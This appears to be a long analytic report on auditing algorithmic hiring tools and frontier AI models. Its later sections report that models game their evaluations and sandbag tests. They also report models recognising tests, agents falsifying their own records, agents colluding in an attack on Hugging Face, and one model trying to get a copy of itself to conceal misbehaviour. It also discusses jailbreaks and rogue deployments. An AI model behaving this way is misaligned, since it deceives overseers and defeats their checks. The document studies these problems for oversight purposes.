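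In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Of these, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. An earlier, smaller collection had seemed more reassuring, with 96% of its 386 ratios above 0.8. The two results are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit has 15 ratios and each has an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance that at least one does is 46%.

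Missing data makes even these figures doubtful. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and another x applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate lies between

s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

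Suppose the tool selected 40 of a group's 100 known applicants, and 50 more applicants are of unknown race. The group's true selection rate could be from 27% to 60%. If the most selected group has a rate of 50%, the reported impact ratio is 0.8, but the true one could be from 0.53 to 1.2. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios in the real audits would have been below 0.8. That case is unlikely, because it assigns every unknown applicant to a single group. When Gerchick and colleagues instead divided the unknown applicants in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

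Employers could narrow these ranges at almost no cost by publishing how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. If the tool selected 20 of the 50 in the example, the group's rate must be between 31% and 50%.

Some audits used no data from real applicants. The rules allow "test data" when an employer has too few records, and 16% of audit reports relied on it. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores are unrelated to race or sex, so the ratios will be close to 1.0 in any large sample, however the tool treats real applicants. The rules also let auditors pool data from several employers. An employer can therefore publish an audit that contains little or nothing about its own hiring.

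### Employers that publish no audit

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for audits of hiring software by 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions, and employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. Two companies can therefore use identical software and only one may have to audit it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it.

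Employers also have a financial reason not to publish audits. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a published audit with a low ratio could help someone bring a much costlier discrimination case. Published audits therefore probably over-represent tools with good results, and no analysis of those audits alone can correct for that.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says DCWP struggled to identify violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's summary, reports that the city reviewed 32 companies and found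 one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17. It also reports that the city received two complaints in two years and that only three of the auditors' 12 test calls reached the right place.

The low number of complaints is weak evidence of fair hiring, because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about. The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with more money and staff, and lists algorithmic decisions among the department's early priorities. Stricter enforcement should produce more audits, but those audits will still compare selection rates.

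### Guessing race from names and addresses

New York City forbids auditors to guess an applicant's race, but auditors in other fields often have to. US law requires lenders to collect applicants' race for mortgages but generally bars them from collecting it for other loans. Regulators therefore have direct records for mortgages and have relied on guesses for car loans. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) reports that insurance regulators in Colorado and New York also contemplate using inferred race.

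The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and places:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / total

The total is the sum of the same product over all races. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and an area is home to 0.03% of all Black Americans and 0.01% of all White Americans. The probability that a resident with that surname is Black is 0.5 × 0.03 / (0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.01), or 75%. The method assumes that people of the same race with different surnames are equally likely to live in any given area. This assumption fails when relatives live near one another.

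Xin and colleagues tested a version of the surname method that also uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. It assigned each person their most probable race and was right about 81% of the time. But it labelled 32% of Black voters as White (140,072 of 433,825) and 82,036 White voters as Black. *STRATA* (2025) reports that the surname method was wrong for 15.1% of people in Florida voter data, and that it often labels minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as White.

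These errors mix members of different groups, which tends to hide differences between the groups. Suppose a tool selects 40% of White people and 30% of Black people, so the true impact ratio is 0.75. With the North Carolina errors between these two groups, and if mislabelled people are typical of their own group, the measured rates would be about 39% and 32%. The measured ratio would be 0.83, so the tool would appear to pass the four-fifths rule even though it fails.

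But mislabelled people are often not typical, and the measured gap can then be too large. Xin and colleagues assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postal area. With self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'. Random mislabelling alone would have reduced the measured gap to $1.71, but guessed race increased it to $3.42, probably because the method tends to label residents of mostly Black areas as Black, and premiums also depend on the area. *STRATA* cites a study of small-business lending in which such errors biased the measured gap in loan approvals by up to 43%.

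An auditor who can only guess people's race can't tell whether the measured gap is smaller or larger than the real one. Even a modest sample of self-reported race from the same population would help, provided the people who answer resemble those who don't.

### The case for keeping race private

Collecting everyone's race would make the audit more accurate but put the people it is supposed to protect at risk. Drawing on their work at LinkedIn, Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) list several dangers in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*. Someone might identify individuals from supposedly aggregate results, or reuse a fairness dataset to discriminate. Users may also stop trusting a company that holds such records. The risks grow as a company collects more data and keeps it longer.

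About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have volunteered their race. For the rest, the company calculates BISG probabilities and uses them as weights, so a member who is 75% likely to be Black has a weight of 0.75 in the average for Black members. One team holds the probabilities and another holds the ranking system's results. The teams exchange encrypted records, decrypt only the group totals and delete the individual data afterwards.

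LinkedIn found low bias in two ranking systems this way. A system passes its test if the groups' confidence intervals all overlap. Less precise measurements have wider intervals, which makes the test easier to pass. For one of the systems, every group's score was less than 80% of the score for the full test dataset. Osoba and colleagues think this is most likely because they had to restrict the test to part of the US membership. They excluded members outside the US, whom US census data can't describe, and residents of some states with stricter privacy laws.

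### Differential privacy

Encryption hides the records during the calculation, but the published totals can still reveal something about an individual. If an employer reports 20 selected applicants from a small group one day and 21 the next, anyone who knows who applied in between knows the result. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise. For any two datasets that differ in one person's record, and any set of possible results S, it requires

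P(result in S from the first) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S from the second)

The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.1, one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11.

For a count, the usual method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and is symmetric. One person changes a count by at most one, so the noise needs a scale of 1/ε. Its standard deviation is √2/ε, or about 14 people when ε = 0.1. The table compares the error this adds to a selection rate with ordinary sampling error, assuming the group's size is public and the true rate is 30%.

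| Group size | Privacy noise (percentage points) | Sampling error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28 | 6.5 |
| 500 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.28 | 0.65 |

The noise added for privacy barely affects the rate for the group of 5,000, but it makes the rate for the group of 50 useless. The difference between two groups of 50 would have noise of 40 points. New York's 2% rule also lets auditors leave out the smallest groups, whose impact ratios can change completely when a few records are missing. An audit can therefore give precise results for men and women but almost no information about Native Hawaiian applicants.

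The noise adds no bias to a count, and auditors can state its size exactly, which makes it easier to handle than errors in guessed race. But they can't remove it by publishing the same count many times and averaging, because each release reveals a little more. Ten releases at ε = 0.1 together give only as much protection as one release at ε = 1.

A single release at ε = 1 would reduce the noise for the group of 50 to 2.8 points, so the choice of ε matters as much as the choice of metric. LinkedIn uses ε = 4.5 for its members' self-reported race. With six categories, its method keeps the true answer about 95% of the time and otherwise replaces it with another category at random. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that ε = 4.5 would give weak protection by itself, and they also rely on the encryption and deletion.

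### Invented conversations

Conversations with chatbots can reveal far more than a job application. People discuss their symptoms, debts and thoughts of suicide, and the details may identify them even without a name. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) explains that AI companies usually can't share these conversations with outside researchers. Most evaluators therefore invent the user's side of the conversation.

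*SAFE-Teen* (2026) contains 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, about topics such as self-harm, unsafe medical advice and unhealthy reliance on chatbots. About half include an added prompt with the user's age range (13 to 17) and an instruction to put the teenager's safety first. Simulation lets researchers compare chatbots with and without this prompt while exposing no real teenager to a worse chatbot. But they can't learn from it how often real teenagers have such conversations or how they would react. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients did better than real ones.

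### Test prompts compared with real traffic

OpenAI has compared how its models behave on test prompts with how they behave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model wrote the next reply, and another AI model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers ran the same checks on the new model's real conversations. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and published only overall rates.

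They compared this method with OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of some type of forbidden content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%), little better than chance. The challenging prompts can show whether a new model resists them, but they are a poor sample of what users ask.

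Test prompts are also easy to recognise, and a model that can recognise a test may behave better during it. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it identified at least 98.9% of those from each group of conventional tests as tests, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It classified only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests.

For GPT-5.4, forecasts from replayed conversations were on average no more accurate than assuming nothing would change from the previous model. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The replay forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test system and the live one, which better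 engineering could reduce.

Privacy rules also excluded temporary chats, business customers' conversations, and those of users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People may well choose a temporary chat for their most sensitive questions. The check after release excluded the same conversations, so its results don't show how accurate the forecasts would be for them.

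Outside researchers can replay public conversations instead. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, from users who agreed to publication in return for free use of ChatGPT. Sheahan and Carroll had newer OpenAI models answer about 100,000 of them and compared the results with the company's private data. The estimated failure rates were typically within a factor of three of the real ones, but 95% of them fell only within a factor of 11. Errors were about 37 times larger for failures involving longer tasks and tools, such as false claims to have finished the work, than for other failures. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no such tasks. Only OpenAI could measure these errors, because the check required its private data.

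### Counting conversations or people

A company can protect its users' privacy by having a model read their conversations and publishing only totals, but the result depends on whether it counts conversations or users. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real health conversations in four countries of the Global South and rated each by its least safe reply. About one conversation in five was high-risk, but most users in every country had at least one. If each conversation has an independent 20% chance of being high-risk, a user with four conversations has a 59% chance of having at least one that is high-risk.

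The study also found that in Nigeria, women's conversations were high-risk more than twice as often as men's. An overall rate would have hidden this difference, and an evaluator without data on users' sex could not have found it.

Counting affected people requires linking each user's conversations, which is impossible once account identifiers are removed. A company could link them on its own systems before removing the identifiers, then publish only the number of affected users, with noise added. Even at ε = 0.1, the noise would be only about 14 people, which hardly matters in a count of thousands or millions.

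## Outside testing in the weeks before release

A company can count affected users only after releasing a model. Before then it has to rely on tests, and the leading developers let outside organisations run some of them. These organisations mostly look for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and for ways round a model's safeguards. They often have only days or weeks, so time can limit them more than money or computing power.

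METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since 2023, of which METR carried out 12 in partnership with the developer. A partnership of this kind usually has five steps:

1. The two sides agree on terms, normally including a non-disclosure agreement. METR accepts no payment, but companies give it access to their models and the tokens to run them.
2. The developer opens a near-final checkpoint to the testers through an API. It may add a version with fewer safeguards and some results of its own tests.
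3. The testers run their tasks, read transcripts and try to work out which failures reflect the model's limits and which come from faults in the test.
4. The developer reviews the draft report.
5. The developer summarises the findings in its system card, a document that it publishes with a new model, and the testers may publish a fuller report.

The developer's review can limit what the public learns. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the report as formal oversight. METR still criticises developers that share confidential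 material with it. In its review of an Anthropic risk report, published in May 2026, METR concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from automated research.

### How much time and access testers get

Charnock and colleagues, writing in January 2026, describe testing windows ranging from no access before release to more than 20 business days. The top of that range seems to have been rare or hypothetical at the time, because they also say that no leading company appeared to have given outsiders that long. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

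Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for such tests:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including earlier checkpoints, written reasoning and versions without safety training or filters | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
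| AL2 | Grey-box, adding log-probabilities and further training on the tester's own data | Substantial, adding details of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | White-box, adding all internal values | Comprehensive, adding a breakdown of the training data and full internal reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

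A test that lasts less than a week does not meet even the lowest level. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 today. They knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

The figure of 20 business days comes from the EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that developers of the most advanced models can follow to meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code says evaluators must have time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues call the 20 days a requirement, which is somewhat stronger than the code's wording.

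The code sets stricter requirements for the quality of the tests. Signatories must draw out at least as much of the model's ability as people likely to misuse it could. They must give evaluators enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They may not store or analyse outside testers' prompts or the model's replies without permission.

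A company can skip outside evaluators if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified. It can also skip them if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already passed a full assessment or was on the market before the code. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the older one on lightweight benchmarks. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. Benchmarks that cost little to run therefore help determine whether anyone runs the more expensive outside evaluation. If the benchmarks miss a new ability, the company may never invite the outsiders who could have found it.

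### What fits into a short window

Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. They rely on existing tools, such as public benchmarks and shared prompts. They usually lack the time to design a new test, build an agent set-up that suits the model, or repeat failed runs. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations simply prompted the model as a user would. An agent also needs tools and a working environment, and either can break in a way that looks like a failure of the model.

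Evaluators can do some of this work before the window opens by writing tasks and trying them on older models. OpenAI says that its regular outside testers build up knowledge of its safeguards from one launch to the next. But a short window leaves too little time for the work that depends on the new model itself, such as finding the prompts and tools that suit it, tracing the causes of its failures and following up on surprising results. Without that work, the test will tend to underestimate what the model can do.

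METR ran into this problem in 2024 when it tested OpenAI's o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. Neither did better on METR's tasks than the best public model METR had tested, but those scores gave only a lower bound on their abilities. A decision about release depends on the most a model can do, and METR could not confidently put an upper bound on that for either model.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows what a ready-made test can contribute. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, gave the model harmless, dual-use and high-risk prompts. The model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%, and it answered 99% of the safe ones correctly. OpenAI's own test on severe biology prompts found that the model replied safely 94% of the time, even without the filters around it. The two figures could both be right, since the tests may use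 different prompts and scoring rules, but they give very different impressions of the safeguards.

A short test can prove that a flaw exists. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests, in every round of its cybersecurity testing, often within hours. AISI had unusually good access, including the exact wording of the safety policy and instant feedback on what the filters had flagged. More time would mainly have helped to show that no such jailbreak remains, which would take far longer than finding one.

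Deeper access can partly make up for limited time. Access to log-probabilities, for example, reduces random variation in results, so evaluators need fewer samples. But Charnock and colleagues warn that different kinds of access do not fully substitute for one another, and internal documents are of little use to a team without time to read them.

### METR's tests of o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measure is a time horizon like AISI's, but it uses a 50% success rate instead of 80%, so their figures are not comparable. In April 2025 METR published an assessment of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini after 15 days of work on earlier checkpoints. OpenAI's summary gives o3 a time horizon of about an hour and a half.

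METR also caught o3 cheating in about 1% of its attempts, concentrated in certain tasks. In one, which asked the model to make a program run faster on a GPU, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by altering the timer to record an implausibly short time. METR scored these runs as zero. Because cheating was so rare overall, a different scoring rule for it could not have changed the total much.

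By June 2026, test results depended largely on the scoring rule. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. It also gave METR access to the model's raw written reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI answered questions about risk and told METR about internal incidents. Yet METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard agent program. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

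METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Seven months earlier, METR had given GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

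The rule for scoring cheating can change the result a lot. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at day-long tasks, solving four honestly, failing three and cheating on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (four out of seven) if those attempts are left out and 70% if cheating counts as success. The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, so the first rule puts it below a day and the other two put it above. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the longest of METR's tasks take a person about a day. Any much longer horizon is an extrapolation, and leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

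Each rule also depends on a doubtful assumption. If METR counts cheating as failure, it assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and if it counts cheating as success, it assumes that the model could have. If it leaves those attempts out, it assumes that they resemble the rest, although a model may cheat more on tasks it finds hard. Reading the model's reasoning can help to identify cheating, but it does not show how well the model would have done honestly. METR would have had to close the loopholes and run the tasks again to find out. METR also says that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect the rate of cheating, and testing that would take another experiment and more time.

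METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be correct, but after the outside measurement failed, it depended partly on the developer's own figures, which an independent test is supposed to check.

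### Harm before the final checkpoint

A test just before release comes too late to prevent harm during development. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and a model that writes code or runs experiments for its developer can do damage during that period. OpenAI monitored its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol and found several incidents, which it shared with METR. In some of them, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

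The final checkpoint also contains little evidence of how training shaped it. Suppose a model deceives its users in 5% of outsiders' tests in March and in none in June. An auditor who sees only the June model cannot tell that anything changed. Even outsiders who tested both versions would not know whether training removed the tendency or taught the model to hide it. To find out, they would want to test the checkpoints in between and know what the developer rewarded and penalised.

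METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly. OpenAI had avoided training the model on its written reasoning, which reduces the pressure to conceal intentions, and OpenAI's monitoring had caught the incidents. METR reasons that the same methods would probably catch worse tendencies too. If future models misbehaved much less, METR says it could become more worried, because they might have learned to evade detection. A falling rate of observed misbehaviour could therefore reflect either better behaviour or better concealment. METR says a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot determine which, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems. Assessors who work inside AI companies may get that access.

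After testing o3, METR said that capability tests on a fully trained model support only limited assurances, and that testing during development might be important. The EU's code requires signatories to test models throughout development, at points they choose, such as after a certain amount of training. But these tests can be "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated ones, and need not meet the standards for the full assessment before release, which include using outside evaluators.

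If outsiders test a model earlier, the developer may still change it afterwards. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change so much during a 20-day window that the evaluators have a different version from the one the public gets. Early testing may therefore miss abilities that appear later, but waiting for the final version leaves the company little time to act on the findings.

### Models that recognise a test

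Evaluation awareness means that a model detects that it is being tested. OpenAI's comparison of test prompts with real conversations had shown that models can easily detect conventional tests. If a model then behaves differently, the test gives a biased estimate of how it behaves in ordinary use. Before release there are few real users to observe, so outside testers depend on artificial tests, and the ready-made ones that fit a short testing window may be the easiest for a model to recognise.

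Models can also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed in evaluations to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal. The goals in its instructions strongly affected this behaviour, so the tests don't show how often it would happen without those goals. When Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it gave the model an incentive to answer questions wrongly, but the model's accuracy did not drop.

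Evaluators usually measure evaluation awareness by how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have improved by that measure. According to Forkast, a news site, Apollo found such remarks in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. But a model may recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. In one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was also completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. A model that tries to please its examiners but misjudges what they want could score too high or too low, so the direction of the bias is unknown.

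A simple calculation shows how much evaluation awareness could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate r when it does not suspect a test, and never misbehaves when it does. If it suspects a test in a share a of the samples, then

measured rate = (1 − a) × r

If the true rate of misbehaviour were 10%, the measured rate would be 5.7% if the model suspected a test in 43% of samples, and 8.4% if it suspected one in 16%. The measured rate would rise by almost half between the two cases, even though the model behaved the same outside tests. An auditor who knew a, the share of samples in which the model suspected a test, could correct for this by dividing the measured rate by 1 − a. But the model's written remarks reveal only part of its suspicion, so the true a may be higher and the correction too small.

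### The developers' case for limits

Developers argue for keeping outside tests short and shallow partly because testing can leak secrets and strain staff. They also argue that a tester who receives a model without safeguards could use it to plan a cyberattack, and that a longer window may delay the launch. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says outside assessments supplement a company's internal ones and can confirm the company's claims, add independence and supply missing expertise "where appropriate".

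The British security think tank RUSI (2026) worked with 39 experts, some of them from AI companies, to match each kind of access with its risks. This is more useful than a general appeal to security because an API connection and a copy of the weights carry very different risks. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies could deal with most of the danger by using ordinary precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts, logs of testers' actions, supervised reading rooms and non-disclosure agreements. A company could also appoint one person to coordinate the tests, and common standards would save time negotiating terms.

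Security is a better reason to limit how deep a tester's access goes than how long it lasts. A tester who has used an API safely for one week adds some risk by using it for a fourth week, but not a new kind of risk. Release dates better explain the short windows, and companies can choose those dates. Starting on 3 June 2026, OpenAI gave four private organisations more than a month to attack the safeguards of GPT-5.6, and it fixed problems while they worked. That is longer than any window Charnock and colleagues had found, though the testing was meant to find jailbreaks, not to measure the model's full abilities.

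Companies may also agree on common terms for outside testing. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body to test advanced models before release. If all of them had to allow the same minimum period for testing, none would fall behind the others by waiting.

### Whether companies act on the findings

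A longer or deeper test makes the public safer only if someone acts on the result. OpenAI says it dealt with everything the four private organisations found before it launched GPT-5.6. It also worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to uncover similar ones. The outside findings evidently changed the product, but fixing a jailbreak is a much smaller step than postponing a release.

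The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for such responses across the industry. Stephen Casper and three other researchers collected 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and evaluation organisations, containing 1,120 separate findings. They classified 211 findings as evidence of a credible safety hazard in a particular model or company, and 179 of these met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings in some form, but only one case involved binding action.

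The 86% figure counts serious findings that received no public, attributed response. This is only a proxy for inaction, because a company may repair a flaw quietly or credit its own staff. The sample also includes outside evaluations that companies had not asked for and might feel less obliged to answer. But it could not include findings that a developer kept out of print through a confidentiality agreement. The study gives good evidence that outsiders usually cannot verify a response, and weaker evidence about how often companies respond.

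Casper and colleagues compare AI testing with the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal rules for access, for the company's response, and for checking that the remedy works. Under such rules, a company that had blocked a jailbreak might have to let the testers attack the repaired version, so it would need to leave time for a second round of testing before release.

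## Assessors working inside AI companies

Outsiders who ran a second round of tests on a repaired model would still learn only how it behaves in those tests. They would not learn whether the company's monitors can catch an agent that misbehaves while working for the company's staff, or whether training taught the model to hide misbehaviour. The evidence on those questions is in training records, monitoring logs and conversations with engineers. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the company to examine its internal systems and question its staff.

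Deeper access changes what the assessor measures. A test score describes one model, but in late 2025 METR (2025) announced that it would assess the risk of losing control of AI for each company as a whole. METR now proposes three questions for such assessments:

- Could training be hiding evidence of worse misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions) than the company has seen?
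- Could the company's internal agents cause serious harm without anyone catching them?
- How much is AI speeding up the company's own progress?

No benchmark answers any of these. The assessor has to weigh many kinds of evidence, nearly all of which belongs to the company.

### Internal agents at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw written reasoning. Each also gave METR non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly the company was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. After each company decided which non-public details METR could disclose, METR wrote a single public report.

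METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). Only the assessment of means resembles an ordinary test of ability. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, part of the evidence came from a red-teamer (a person who plays the attacker) who worked inside Anthropic for three weeks.

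METR concluded that in February and March 2026, internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents lacked the means to make those deployments highly robust against security measures and monitoring, though METR expected this to change substantially within months. The conclusion has no error bar, so "plausibly" could mean a 10% chance or a 60% chance. Nobody else can repeat the analysis without the companies' private data.

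The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But a company could leave silently until it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. The companies could also redact non-public details, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies influenced such decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, though a regulator would want them when deciding which company to inspect first.

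### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, is based on six days at OpenAI's premises. The two sides had agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did and in what order, how they worked together and why they joined the attack. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work.

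The investigators learned things that no test score would have shown:

- About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.
- The agents seemed to want to understand the test's automatic scorer so that they could fool it. Many had received tasks that, by mistake, had no valid solution.
- In about 7% of the transcripts that the team evaluated, an agent had successfully falsified part of its own record, always on a small scale.

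The falsified records matter for other audits too, because assessors who study agents usually treat transcripts as a reliable account of what happened.

The team had about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long. To read them all during their six days on site, the three investigators would each have had to finish about 72 a day. Even with unusually good access, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose classifications replaced those of human readers. They describe these agents as often unreliable. The team used roughly $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI, ten times what Kapoor and colleagues spent on their whole agent leaderboard.

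The investigators corrected at least one mistake because they had extra time on site. They had thought a recurring label referred to a phase of the agents' project, and learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent. The original plan had allowed for one two-day visit. METR credits OpenAI with inviting the team back and supplying a fuller set of transcripts after the team pointed out gaps.

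The agreement left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies. The investigators could read what the main model's agents had done, but they could not query the model itself to test whether it would behave differently if one detail of the situation changed.

Those omissions include much of what METR thinks a full investigation should cover. According to The Decoder, a news site, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies would address the root causes. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. The six days of work produced a detailed account of the attack, with little evidence about how likely a further attack is.

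OpenAI's redactions were fairly light. The private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the team paraphrased others. The team also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. METR says this concern affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

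OpenAI also published its own report, which the outside team did not see beforehand and had no mandate to check. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two reports in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). He found that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew and contained little reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture, while the outside team's report was far more revealing. That is good evidence for bringing in outsiders. But the outside team's questions were about the agents, so it could not examine the company's decisions either.

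### Eleven weeks with Anthropic

METR's access at Anthropic has grown in stages. In early 2026, it reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage (METR, 2026). In May, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from automated research. Part of the problem was a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. A reviewer with only the document could point out these flaws but could not collect better data.

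METR then got access to some of the data. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

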